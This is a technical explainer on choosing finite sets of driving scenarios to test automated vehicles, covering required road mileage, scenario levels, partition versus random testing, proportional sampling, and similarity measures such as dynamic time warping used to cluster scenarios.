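# Choosing a finite set of driving scenarios to test automated vehicles: clustering, sampling and completeness

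## Why automated vehicles are tested on selected scenarios

Scenario-based testing is a way to judge whether an automated vehicle drives safely. Engineers describe short traffic situations, such as a car pulling into the lane just ahead, run the driving software through each one, mostly in a simulator, and check whether it responds safely. They call the vehicle being tested the ego vehicle, and the version of its driving software the system under test. Traffic can produce endlessly many situations and a test team can run only some of them, so engineers group similar situations and test a few from each group.

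An automated vehicle can be tested by driving it on public roads and comparing its collision count with that of human drivers, but this requires too much driving. The advantage of road testing is that nobody has to decide which situations matter, because the car meets them about as often as they really occur.

### How far a car would have to drive

If a car has the same small probability F of a collision in every kilometre, independently of the others, the chance that it covers n kilometres without a collision is (1 − F)ⁿ, or about e^(−nF). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below F, a tester needs a collision-free run so long that a car with rate F would complete it only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−nF) to 0.05 gives nF ≈ 3, so the run must be about 3/F kilometres, which is three times the mean distance between collisions that the tester wants to show.

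In the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020), Simon Burton of the car supplier Bosch used German crash statistics to estimate how far an automated vehicle must drive to show statistically that it is as safe as human drivers. Human drivers average 3.85 million km between collisions, so the vehicle would have to drive about 11.6 million km without one. The distance is longer for deaths, which are rarer. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, uses the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and calculates that automated vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

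These distances are minimums because they assume no collisions. One collision raises the factor from 3 to about 4.7, which brings the German distance to more than 18 million km. A car exactly as good as the benchmark has, by construction, only a one in twenty chance of covering the minimum distance without a collision, and a car ten times better still has about a one in four chance of having at least one. Other claims require far more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to cover 8.8 billion miles to estimate a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20%.

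Evidence gathered before road testing can reduce the number of test miles needed. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) let an assessor state how confident they already are that the car meets its safety goal, then calculated the miles required under the least favourable assumptions compatible with that statement. An assessor who is 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver needs 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million, while one who is only 10% confident needs 476 million. The assessor must have evidence to justify this prior confidence, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that simulation could provide some of it.

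These calculations also assume that the car does not change, but developers change their software constantly. Burton argues that every change to the driving function or its environment resets the count to zero, and *Certified Control* (2021) makes the same point about changes to the code. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts that statistical models of how failure rates fall from version to version can give some confidence in a new version, though each version still needs its own road testing. These models are of doubtful use for components that learn from data, because engineers cannot explain well enough how the new version differs from the old. Zhao and colleagues make the best case against a full reset. They argue that if a simple, unchanging safety subsystem prevents most crashes, the overall crash rate may stay roughly constant while the learned parts change.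 They offer this only as a first approximation, because a new learned component also changes which failures the subsystem has to catch.

A decade after the RAND report, one company has driven the distance. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had on the same roads. This is strong evidence, but it does not settle whether a new version is fit for release. The company pools the miles of many software releases, gives no separate result for deaths because it has too few miles for one, and judges each new release by a different process before putting it on the road. The evidence also weakens quickly when the record is split up. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, a study by the US Insurance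 Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million driverless miles. The crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers overall, but 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small.

### What counts as a scenario

Engineers who choose the test situations themselves need a precise term for one. A scenario is usually defined as a sequence of scenes over time, where a scene is a snapshot of the surroundings and everyone in them. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, a 2021 review, uses this definition, as do many other papers, including *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026). *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021) adds that the description should be quantitative and contain every event that matters to the ego vehicle. In practice, a scenario describes a short stretch of traffic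 over time, covering the road, the conditions, the other road users and what they do.

A driving scenario alone does not define what counts as passing. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) reserves the term "test case" for a scenario with pass and fail criteria. A reported pass rate depends on those criteria. For example, a system that misses the car ahead by half a metre passes if the criterion is "no collision" but fails if it is "keep a safe distance".

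The relevant scenarios depend on the vehicle. A developer declares an operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is meant to drive. A system built only for dry motorways does not need to be tested on snow, and its test results do not show how it would perform there.

Scenarios can be described at different levels of detail, and nearly everyone uses the three levels proposed by Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*. The levels are meant to serve both experts, who want readable sentences when they discuss hazards, and simulators, which require exact numbers. For example, a car cutting in ahead of the ego vehicle can be described at each of the three levels.

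| Level | What it contains | The cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| Functional scenario | A description in words | On a motorway, a slower car moves into the ego vehicle's lane just ahead of it |
| Logical scenario | Parameters with ranges of values | Gap of 5 to 90 metres, closing speed of 0 to 20 metres per second |
| Concrete scenario | One value for every parameter | Gap of 30 metres, closing speed of 10 metres per second |

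One logical scenario can contain both trivial tests and tests that no driver could pass by braking. The gap is the distance between the two cars at the moment of the cut-in, and the closing speed is how much faster the ego vehicle is going. The gap divided by the closing speed is the time to collision, the time left if neither car changes speed. In the table's concrete scenario it is three seconds. If the ego vehicle brakes at once and the other car holds its speed, avoiding contact takes a steady deceleration of v²/2d, where v is the closing speed and d the gap. Here that is about 1.7 metres per second squared, which is gentle braking. With the most dangerous values in the same logical scenario, a gap of 5 metres and a closing speed of 20 metres per second, it is 40 metres per second squared, several times what tyres can deliver on a dry road.

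Menzel and colleagues allow a logical scenario to include not only parameter ranges but also the probability of each value in real traffic and conditions that link parameters, for example that an overtaking car must be faster than the car it overtakes. Engineers can also start from recorded drives. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) describes how they find a concrete scenario in the data and assign it to a logical scenario if its values fall inside the ranges.

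A scenario called "concrete" may still leave some behaviour open. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes scenarios that fix every road user's full path from those that fix only a set of attributes. In the second kind, the outcome depends on how the simulated cars react to one another. *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Schütt, Otten and Sax, 2023) used this kind in one of its two experiments. The other car at the junction followed a simple behaviour model and tried to reach the meeting point at the same moment as the ego vehicle, so the outcome depended on the driving under test as well as on the chosen values.

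### Why a grid does not work

The scenario space is the set of all concrete scenarios under consideration. For the cut-in, it is a rectangle with the gap along one side and the closing speed along the other. Each point in it is a possible test, and there are infinitely many. A natural way to get a finite set is to use a grid, for example by taking ten gaps and ten closing speeds and running all 100 combinations.

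Testing every combination is easy with two parameters. But a real cut-in also depends on the ego vehicle's speed, how sharply the other car moves across, whether it then brakes, the width and curve of the lane, the grip of the road and how far the sensors can see. At ten values each, two parameters need 100 runs, six need a million and ten need ten billion. If one run takes a minute of computing, the 100 runs finish in under two hours, the million take nearly two years and the ten billion take about 19,000 years. A thousand computers would reduce that to about 19 years, for one logical scenario and one version of the software. Using twenty values instead of ten would multiply the runs for ten parameters by 1,024.

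Even a grid small enough to run in full leaves untested values between its points. Ten evenly spaced gaps between 5 and 90 metres lie 9.4 metres apart. At a closing speed of 11.1 metres per second, the two smallest gaps leave 0.45 and 1.3 seconds to a collision. If a system fails at the first and passes at the second, the tester still does not know where between them the failures stop. The grid also misses any band of failures that lies wholly between two neighbouring values. Neurohr and colleagues point out that reducing continuous ranges to a finite list of values always leaves some values untested. Schütt and colleagues cite work by Mori and others in which a grid missed scenarios more critical, that is, closer to a collision, than any it contained.

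A grid also wastes most of its runs. In their other experiment, Schütt and colleagues had the ego vehicle turn right at a crossing while a truck and a second car hid a pedestrian from view. They varied three parameters: the starting position of the ego vehicle, how long the pedestrian waited, and the speed of the second car. An optimisation algorithm chose about 400 simulations one after another, and the results showed that the speed of the second car made almost no difference. A grid of ten values per parameter would have taken 1,000 runs, 900 of which would have nearly repeated the other 100. Engineers can't safely leave out such runs beforehand, because they need to run tests to learn how the system behaves.

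### From traffic to a verdict

In the usual workflow, engineers collect scenarios from recorded traffic and crash reports, or define them from traffic law and expert knowledge, and write them up as logical scenarios. They group similar ones, either under types that experts have named or with a clustering algorithm. From each group they select concrete scenarios to run, which may be typical, the most dangerous or drawn at random. They simulate these, repeat a smaller number on a test track or the road to check that the simulator can be trusted, and judge every run against its criteria. Their conclusion about the system's safety then becomes part of the argument for its release. Published schemes divide this process differently. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) has only three steps, generation,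 execution and evaluation, whereas Neurohr and colleagues make writing the safety requirements a separate step.

It is harder to generalise from selected scenarios than from road mileage. Kilometres driven in ordinary service are a sample of ordinary driving, so a clean record over enough of them supports a claim about all driving of that kind, including situations nobody has listed. Selected scenarios don't support such a claim on their own, because people or algorithms chose them. If a system passes 100 chosen cut-ins in a simulator, this strictly shows only that it passed those 100 in that simulator. Any broader claim needs an extra premise about how the chosen tests relate to the untested cases.

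One such premise is smoothness, the assumption that a small change in the scenario makes only a small change in the result. If the system brakes in time at gaps of 30 and 40 metres, with everything else equal, most engineers would say that it also brakes in time at 35. They have good reason to assume this for the mechanics of braking, but less for the software that recognises the car ahead, since learned classifiers can go wrong after minor changes in their input, as Neurohr and colleagues note. Results at neighbouring gaps also don't help with a situation that the engineers never put into the scenario space, such as a trailer coming loose from the car that cuts in. What can be concluded about the scenarios that were not run, and on which assumptions?

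## What a representative test set is meant to achieve

Engineers usually call their tests representative when they use the results to draw conclusions about scenarios they did not run. In scenario-based testing, "representative" can mean three things. A test set may match real traffic, so that each kind of situation makes up the same share of the tests as of everyday driving. It may include every distinct kind of situation at least once, however rare. Or it may concentrate on the situations in which the system is most likely to fail.

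The term "representative sample" was ambiguous before automated driving. In 1979 the statisticians Kruskal and Mosteller found six uses of it, according to *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022). One was a miniature of the population, with the same proportions. Another was coverage, which requires one of each kind and ignores the proportions. A third was praise given without reasons. None of the six meant "likely to reveal failures". *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) treats tests built to expose failures as the opposite of representative, because they do not resemble a program's daily use.

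### Mirroring traffic

In ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 standard on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, "representative" means that the distribution of the data should match the environment. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025) measure this match in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*. They divide driving conditions into 32 categories by weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed, and compare each category's share of the test set with its share of real driving. Half the sum of the absolute differences is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for no overlap. For example, if cut-ins are sorted only by whether the gap is closing, and it is closing in 9% of real cut-ins but 50% of tested ones, the distance is 0.41.

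Nobody knows the exact shares in real traffic, so Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues estimate them from observed counts and prior beliefs, and report a range. Their worked example shows how such a score can mislead. The test set deliberately oversamples hard conditions, which raises the share of urban roads from 40% to about 46%, so its distance from the baseline frequencies must be at least 0.06. The reported distance is below 0.005, probably because the counts used to represent real traffic nearly match the test set itself. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues acknowledge that test sets and traffic statistics often come from the same limited recordings, which can hide biases common to both.

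Matching each parameter separately is not enough either. De Gelder, Hof and colleagues (2022) point out in *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric* that two sets can have the same speeds and distances but pair them differently. A set of cut-ins could have the right spread of gaps and closing speeds, yet combine the highest speeds with the shortest gaps far too often. Their metric compares whole scenarios. They also want it to reward variety, so one score serves two of the three aims.

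The tester also has to decide which traffic the test set should represent. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) compared 706 cut-ins in front of Waymo's automated cars with 3,172 in front of human drivers from the same recordings. The median gap was 7.6 metres for the automated cars and 9.6 metres for the human drivers. A test set that mirrors cut-ins on human drivers would therefore give an automated car too much room.

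### Three sets of twenty cut-ins

Suppose a tester can run only twenty simulations of a cut-in and wants them to match the mix seen in traffic. In 91.4% of the 706 cut-ins that Alhuraish and colleagues recorded in front of the automated car, the gap was not closing when the other car crossed over, so there was no time to collision to measure. In 9.1%, the cars were less than 5 metres apart at the start. These figures each describe a single moment, and a cut-in that starts safely can become dangerous. In one that they replay, the entering car braked as it merged and the time to collision fell to 1.1 seconds. Still, most everyday cut-ins require little response from the car behind. Twenty tests drawn in these proportions contain on average fewer than two with a closing gap, and about one such set in six contains none. If the system passes all twenty, the tester learns that it can handle ordinary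 cut-ins but learns almost nothing about its emergency braking.

A tester looking for failures would choose different runs, such as a cut-in with a gap of 16 metres and a closing speed of 15 metres per second, where avoiding a collision takes a deceleration of about 7 metres per second squared even if the system brakes at once. If the system fails ten of twenty such runs, it has a serious weakness. But the tester can't say how often that weakness would cause a collision on the road, because the set doesn't show how often such cut-ins happen.

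To include every kind of cut-in, the tester might run one with a motorcycle, one with a lorry, one with a car towing a trailer, one at night, one in rain and so on. This set could reveal that a system does not recognise trailers, which both of the other sets might miss. But it gives a kind of cut-in that occurs every few minutes the same weight as one that occurs once a year, and if each example is mild, it tests the brakes no better than the miniature does.

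Recent work tends to treat the aims of a test set separately. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, has one set of common scenarios for typical manoeuvres and another of near-accidents based on collision reports filed with the California Department of Motor Vehicles. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a survey, lists diversity and criticality as separate qualities. Diversity can be measured by counting clusters, for instance, and criticality by time to collision. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) instead starts from a broad set of generated scenarios and replaces the less critical ones with more critical ones, deliberately departing from the proportions of real traffic.

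A catalogue of scenario types can also be checked in a way that depends on what the tests are for. In *Scenario-Representativeness Checking*, Möhlmann, Gerwinn and Garcia Padilla (2019) estimate the probability that a randomly chosen recorded situation matches a type in the catalogue, and compare situations only with regard to stated requirements. For example, a red car cutting in and a blue car cutting in would count as the same situation under a requirement about following distance, but might not under one about recognising vehicles.

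### Grouped tests against random tests

Software engineers studied how to choose a finite set of tests decades before anyone applied the question to driving. In partition testing, they divide a program's possible inputs into groups that do not overlap and test one or a few inputs from each. Hamlet and Taylor call a group homogeneous if the program fails on all of its members or on none. If every group were homogeneous, one test per group would show which inputs fail. But to know that a group is homogeneous, the tester would already have to know how the program behaves on every member, which would make testing unnecessary. Real groups may mix passes and failures, so testing by group may not find more failures than the same number of random tests.

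The comparison needs two formulas. Let f be the failure rate, the probability that the system fails a test drawn at random from all cases. As with collision-free kilometres, n independent random tests all pass with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With k groups, let fᵢ be the failure rate inside group i and nᵢ the number of tests the tester draws at random from it. The chance of at least one failure is then

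1 − (1 − f₁)^n₁ × (1 − f₂)^n₂ × … × (1 − fₖ)^nₖ

The overall rate f is the average of the fᵢ, weighted by each group's share of cases. For a fair comparison, the nᵢ must add up to n.

Take 20 tests, an overall failure rate of 0.5%, and two groups that hold 90% and 10% of the cases. If all the failures lie in the small group, its failure rate is 0.5% divided by 0.1, or 5%. If they all lie in the large group, its rate is 0.5% divided by 0.9, or about 0.56%. The chance of finding at least one failure then depends on how the tester divides the 20 tests:

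| Division of the 20 tests | All failures in the small group | All failures in the large group | Same failure rate in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all cases | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 10 large, 10 small | 40.1% | 5.4% | 9.5% |
| 2 large, 18 small | 60.3% | 1.1% | 9.5% |
| 18 large, 2 small | 9.8% | 9.5% | 9.5% |

The groups are the same in every row and every column, so dividing scenarios into groups does not by itself find failures. The even split quadruples the chance of finding a failure if the small group holds the failures and nearly halves it if the large one does. In *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies*, Nair, James and colleagues (1998), who defend partition testing against some of its critics, convert a grouped test set into the failure rate at which random testing would do equally well. By this measure, the even split works as well as 20 random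 tests of a system that fails five times as often if the small group holds the failures, or a little over half as often if the large one does.

In the early simulations, grouping helped surprisingly little. Duran and Ntafos (1984), in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, simulated programs with 25 or 50 groups of inputs and one test per group. Each group had a 2% chance of being one where almost every input fails; otherwise, fewer than 5% of its inputs failed. Although these groups were nearly homogeneous, testing by group was only slightly better than random testing. Hamlet and Taylor repeated the simulations with other settings, and random testing was always at least 80% as likely as testing by group to find a failure. In the original set-up, 32 random tests did as well as 25 grouped ones. Random testing may therefore be more efficient if forming the groups takes much work. *On the Efficiency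 of Automated Testing* examines how much analysis each systematically chosen test can require before random testing becomes more efficient. For driving scenarios, the answer depends on the simulator, since a few extra runs in a fast one take far less time than the week an engineer might spend defining groups.

Hamlet and Taylor then varied the assumptions to see what makes grouping work. When they made the failure-prone groups harder for random tests to hit, random testing fell to as little as 77% of the effectiveness of grouped testing. When they made the groups less homogeneous, grouped testing lost at most 22% of its effectiveness. They concluded that grouping helps only by putting extra tests in regions where failures are likely, and that a few groups with a high failure rate are more useful than many homogeneous ones.

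The programs were simulated, and the only measure was whether the tests found at least one failure. The result still poses a problem for testers who cluster driving scenarios by similarity and run one from each cluster. Grouping similar scenarios makes the clusters more uniform, but this raises the chance of finding a failure only if some clusters also have much higher failure rates than others and receive more than their share of the tests.

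### Dividing tests in proportion to size

A tester who doesn't know where the failures are can still avoid doing worse than random testing. Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, showed that partition testing is at least as good as random testing if all groups are the same size and get the same number of tests. Chen and Yu later extended this to groups of any size, as *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) describes. It is enough for each group's number of tests to be proportional to its size. In the example, this means 18 tests in the large group and 2 in the small one. The last row of the table shows that the chance of finding a failure then never falls below 9.5%.

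The probability that a random test passes is the arithmetic average of the groups' pass rates, weighted by group size. A proportional set is as likely to pass completely as if each test passed with the weighted geometric average of those rates, which is never larger than the arithmetic average. If the small group passes 95% of the time and the large one always passes, the arithmetic average is 0.99500 and the geometric average is 0.99488. A proportional set is therefore at least as likely to find a failure as a random set of the same size, and the two are equally likely only when every group has the same failure rate.

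Chen and colleagues also report that no other division has this guarantee for every program. Any other division gives some group fewer tests than its size warrants, and random testing can do better if all the failures are in that group. The even split in the example fails in this way.

Exact proportions are often impossible because each group must receive a whole number of tests. Chen and colleagues' algorithm first assigns one test to every group, then gives each further test to the group with the fewest tests relative to its size. For three groups holding 90%, 9% and 1% of the cases, it divides 20 tests into 17, 2 and 1. The guarantee no longer holds exactly, but the smallest group still gets a test.

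Proportional division is safe, but a tester who knows something about the failures can do better, and Chen and colleagues reject the claim that it is optimal. Its gains over random testing are also modest. In one experiment they review, researchers planted errors in published programs, divided the inputs into equal-sized groups and ran one test from each group. This was about 7.5% more effective than random testing on average, and 27% more effective at best.

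Much of the gain comes from spreading the tests out, which helps when failures lie close together. In another experiment, each new test was the candidate farthest from those already run. This method needed far fewer tests to find the first failure in 9 of 12 programs, up to 50% fewer. In the other three, the failures were scattered and the gain was insignificant. Braking failures in a cut-in should lie close together, since they fill the corner of the scenario space where gaps are short and closing speeds high.

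In driving, "proportional to size" is ambiguous, because a group can be large in the scenario space or frequent in traffic. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024) describes a cut-in by a gap of up to 90 metres and a relative speed from 20 metres per second closing to 10 metres per second opening. If a tester draws evenly from this space, the gap is opening in a third of the tests, and about 6% of them need a deceleration above 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. If the tester draws by exposure, meaning how often each cut-in occurs in real traffic, the gap is not closing in about nine tests out of ten, on the Waymo figures. In both cases, proportional division is sure only to do no worse than random testing from the same distribution. Matching the frequencies of everyday traffic exactly therefore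 ensures only that the tests are no worse at finding failures than an equal number of ordinary cut-ins, which is a very weak guarantee.

### Testing where failures are likely

The guarantee protects against the worst case, in which the failures lie in the group that got too few tests. A tester who simply does not know where the failures lie may have reason to give it up. *Partition testing vs. random testing* (Gutjahr, 1999) treats the failure rates as uncertain. If the rates of the k groups are independent and the tester expects the same rate in each, grouped testing is never worse on average than random testing and can be up to k times as likely to find a failure.

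An extreme case shows where the factor comes from. Suppose there are 20 kinds of cut-in, each with an independent 1% chance that the system cannot handle it at all, and that nearly every real cut-in belongs to a single kind. Twenty random tests would then nearly all be of that kind, and would have about a 1% chance of finding a failure. One test of each kind would have an 18% chance. This is the best argument for including every kind of situation, but it assumes that the system is as likely to mishandle a rare kind as a common one. That is reasonable if developers tuned the system mostly on common traffic, and if anything they should expect it to handle rare kinds worse.

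When the tester has better information, Hamlet and Taylor recommend "suspicion testing", which concentrates tests on the parts of a program that are likely to be wrong, such as code by the least experienced programmer or code with a history of failures. Test results can supply similar information about driving scenarios. *DiCriTest* (2025) divides the scenario space into small regions, ranks them by how often their tests turn critical, and then searches the neighbours of the worst ones. If a car that starts half a metre from the kerb touches it, one that starts 0.6 metres away may also touch it at a slightly different steering angle. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, recommend a broader hypothesis, that failures are more common at the extremes of each scenario type. They note that without such a hypothesis,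 nobody can show that random tests from the whole space are generally worse than grouped ones.

The test set that finds the most failures may not make the system safest. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compares testing methods by how reliable a program is after its developers have fixed every failure found. It shows that the method best at finding failures may leave the program less reliable than another method would. Suppose an automated car has one defect that shows up in 1 of 10,000 cut-ins and another that shows up in 1 of 10 million. If a test set always finds the rare defect and never the common one, fixing what it finds removes only about a thousandth of the failures. However, the paper counts all failures as equally serious. If the rare defect kills people and the common one dents bumpers, the developers may be right to look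 for the rare one first.

Failures also occur in different scenarios when the software changes. Hauer and colleagues describe a lane change into a gap between two cars, in which one version of a system comes too close to the car in front. Another version keeps a larger distance and does not change lanes, so the same scenario no longer tests a lane change. A group of scenarios in which the old version's failures were concentrated may contain none of the new version's. The tester has to group the scenarios for a new version before seeing its results, using the scenarios' features and whatever was learned from earlier versions.

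## Measuring how alike two scenarios are

To group scenarios by their features, engineers need a similarity measure, which expresses how alike two scenarios are as a number. This is usually a distance that is 0 for scenarios the measure does not distinguish and grows as scenarios become less alike. A clustering algorithm then puts scenarios with small distances between them into the same group, or cluster. In *Toward Unsupervised Test Scenario Extraction for Automated Driving Systems*, Weber, Thiem and Konigorski (2022) call clustering subjective because there is no ground truth to check it against, and note that what counts as similar depends heavily on the problem.

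Engineers can measure how alike two scenarios are by comparing their parameters, their outcomes, the movements of their vehicles, or lists of numbers that a neural network computes from each scenario. Two scenarios can be close by one of these measures and far apart by another.

### Parameters and outcomes

A cut-in described by its gap and closing speed is a point in a rectangle, and the distance between two cut-ins is the distance between their points. Metres and metres per second must first be put on a common scale, for example by dividing each difference by the length of that parameter's range. If gaps range from 5 to 90 metres and closing speeds from 0 to 20 metres per second, a cut-in at 30 metres and 10 metres per second is closer to one with the same speed and a gap of 40 metres (10/85, or 0.12) than to one with the same gap and a speed of 13 metres per second (3/20, or 0.15). If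 the tester had declared gaps only up to 60 metres, the second would be closer, because the distance to the first would be 10/55, or 0.18.

Distances between parameters are also a poor measure of how much scenarios differ in danger. At a closing speed of 15 metres per second, shortening the gap from 20 to 12 metres raises the deceleration needed to avoid contact from 5.6 to 9.4 metres per second squared, which is about the most that tyres can achieve on a dry road. Shortening it from 80 to 70 metres raises the deceleration only from 1.4 to 1.6. Yet the cut-ins at 70 and 80 metres are farther apart in their parameters than those at 12 and 20.

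Testers concerned with danger can compare outcomes instead, as Schütt and colleagues did when they grouped simulated runs by how criticality changed over time. This requires running the scenarios first, and the result holds only for the software version tested. Two scenarios can also turn out equally well for unrelated reasons. If a system keeps the same distance from a motorcycle as from a lorry, the two runs look identical, but the next version may fail to recognise motorcycles.

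### Movements over time

Most scenarios cannot be reduced to two numbers, so many measures compare the vehicles' movements reading by reading. If the same manoeuvre starts a second later in one recording, comparing simultaneous readings overstates the difference. *Extraction of V2V Encountering Scenarios from Naturalistic Driving Database* (2018) avoids this by applying dynamic time warping to the distance and the angle between two vehicles.

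Suppose that two recordings list the gap to the car ahead once a second, in metres. Recording A reads 30, 20, 10, 10 and recording B reads 30, 30, 20, 12. Comparing them second by second gives a total difference of 0 + 10 + 10 + 2 = 22. Dynamic time warping lets a reading in one recording match several in the other, under three rules:

- The first readings form a pair, and so do the last.
- Every reading has at least one partner.
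- The pairs never go back in time.

The distance is the smallest total difference that any such pairing can achieve. To find it without trying every pairing, a computer fills in a table with one row for each reading of A and one column for each reading of B. Each cell holds the difference between its two readings plus the smallest of the cells above it, to its left and diagonally above to the left:

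D(i, j) = |aᵢ − bⱼ| + min[D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1)]

| | B: 30 | B: 30 | B: 20 | B: 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 30 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 28 |
| A: 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| A: 10 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 2 |
| A: 10 | 50 | 50 | 20 | 4 |

The distance, in the bottom right cell, is 4 instead of 22. The best pairing matches A's 30 with both of B's 30s, A's 20 with B's 20, and both of A's 10s with B's 12. Each of the 10s adds 2 to the distance.

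This tolerance can hide important differences. Suppose a gap is measured once a second and rounded up to the next 10 metres. If it closes from 30 metres at 10 metres per second, the readings are 30, 20, 10. At half that speed, they are 30, 30, 20, 20, 10, 10. The distance between the two sequences is 0, although the faster approach requires four times the deceleration to avoid contact. Engineers can limit how far apart in time paired readings can be. *Faster Retrieval with a Two-Pass Dynamic-Time-Warping Lower Bound* (Lemire, 2008) gives a tenth of the recording's length as a typical limit. *Time Warp Edit Distance with Stiffness Adjustment for Time Series Matching* (Marteau, 2007) instead adds a penalty proportional to the time difference.

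The readings don't have to be single numbers. *VistaScenario* (2024) describes each whole scene as a graph of interacting vehicles, calculates a distance between two scenes, and then warps the sequence of scenes in the same way.

### A distance for motorway traffic

Kerber, Wagner and colleagues (2020), in *Clustering of the Scenario Space for the Assessment of Automated Driving*, designed a distance measure by hand for motorway lane changes. They used highD, which contains drone recordings of 110,516 vehicles on German motorways. They treated each vehicle in turn as the ego vehicle and looked for lane changes by it or by vehicles close enough to matter. A scenario runs from the start of the first lane change to the end of the last one that overlaps with it. This produced 46,681 scenarios, averaging 8.4 seconds. About 60% of the vehicles yielded no scenarios, because no relevant vehicle changed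 lanes.

Kerber and colleagues divided the road around the ego vehicle into eight slots and considered only the nearest vehicle in each. Three slots are ahead of the ego vehicle, in its own lane and the lanes to the left and right, three are behind it in the same lanes, and two are directly beside it. The slots ahead end 100 metres from the centre of the ego vehicle, those behind end at 50 metres, and those beside it are 10 metres long.

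The distance between two scenes is the sum of eight values, one for each of the same slots. If a slot is occupied in both scenes, its value is the difference between the two vehicles' positions along the road divided by 95 metres, the length of the longest slot, so it lies between 0 and 1. A slot that is empty in both scenes has a value of 0. A slot that is occupied in only one scene has a value of 1.5, more than any difference in position, because an extra vehicle changes the structure of the scene. The total lies between 0 and 12.

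For example, take two scenes in which the ego vehicle drives in the left lane of a two-lane carriageway, with one car ahead of it and another to its right:

| Slot | Scene 1 | Scene 2 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead, own lane | Car at 40 m | Car at 59 m | 19/95 = 0.20 |
| Ahead, right lane | Car at 6 m | Empty | 1.50 |
| Beside, right lane | Empty | Car at 4 m | 1.50 |
| The other five | Empty | Empty | 0 |
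| Total | | | 3.20 |

Most drivers would call these scenes nearly the same. But the car on the right is 2 metres further back in scene 2, which puts it in a different slot and adds a penalty of 1.5 twice. If it had stayed in the slot ahead, at 6 metres in one scene and 100 in the other, the penalty would have been only 0.99.

The distance between two scenarios is the average over their scenes, taken five times a second, so a brief mismatch of this kind matters little. But if two cars travel side by side at the same speed, the mismatch can last for the whole scenario. The distance between the scenarios would then be 3.20, close to the study's average of 3.49 for pairs of three-vehicle scenarios.

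Kerber and colleagues compare only scenarios from the same location with the same number of vehicles. They clustered scenarios with three vehicles by repeatedly merging the closest ones, then lowered the limit for merging until a plot of each cluster showed a single type of scenario. In one cluster, for example, the car ahead moves to the right and lets the ego vehicle pass. The evidence that the distance works is therefore their own judgment that the clusters look right. They say there was no existing method to compare it with.

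The results also became more scattered with more vehicles. From three to five vehicles, the average distance rose from 3.49 to 4.68 and the average cluster shrank from 1.89% of the scenarios to 0.72%, which implies an increase from about 53 clusters to 139. Kerber and colleagues conclude that each added vehicle makes the scenarios harder to group and that the amount of data needed grows exponentially.

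The calculation does not use the ego vehicle's speed. If the same formation of cars travels at 80 km/h in one scenario and 180 km/h in another, the distance between the scenarios is 0, and one test would stand for both. But a gap of 40 metres lasts 1.8 seconds at 80 km/h and 0.8 seconds at 180, and if the traffic ahead stops, the braking distance is about five times as long at the higher speed.

When one scenario is longer than the other, Kerber and colleagues compare them only until the shorter one ends. If the two match for the four seconds that the shorter one lasts, their distance is also 0, even if the car ahead then brakes hard in the longer one. Kerber and colleagues acknowledge both problems and, for the second, suggest penalizing unequal length or leaving out very short scenarios.

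### When distances do not add up

A distance is a metric if it is the same in both directions, is 0 only between identical items, and satisfies the triangle inequality, which requires that the distance from L to M is never greater than the distance from L to S plus the distance from S to M. Kerber and colleagues' rule breaks this inequality. If a short scenario S matches the beginning of two longer ones, L and M, which then develop differently, S is at distance 0 from both, although L and M may be far apart. Dynamic time warping also breaks the inequality. Lemire's example can be read as three cars, each recorded 21 times. The first never brakes, the second brakes at 1 metre per second squared for a single reading, and the third brakes equally hard for 19 readings. The distance from the first car to the second is 1, and from the second to the third it is 0, because the single braking reading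 can match all 19. The distance from the first to the third is 19.

A tester who runs one representative on behalf of a cluster wants every member to be close to it. If every member lies within a distance r of the representative and the triangle inequality holds, no two members are more than 2r apart. Without the inequality, the tester loses this guarantee. A cluster can then contain both the car that never brakes and the one that brakes for 19 readings, with the car that brakes once, briefly, as a representative close to both.

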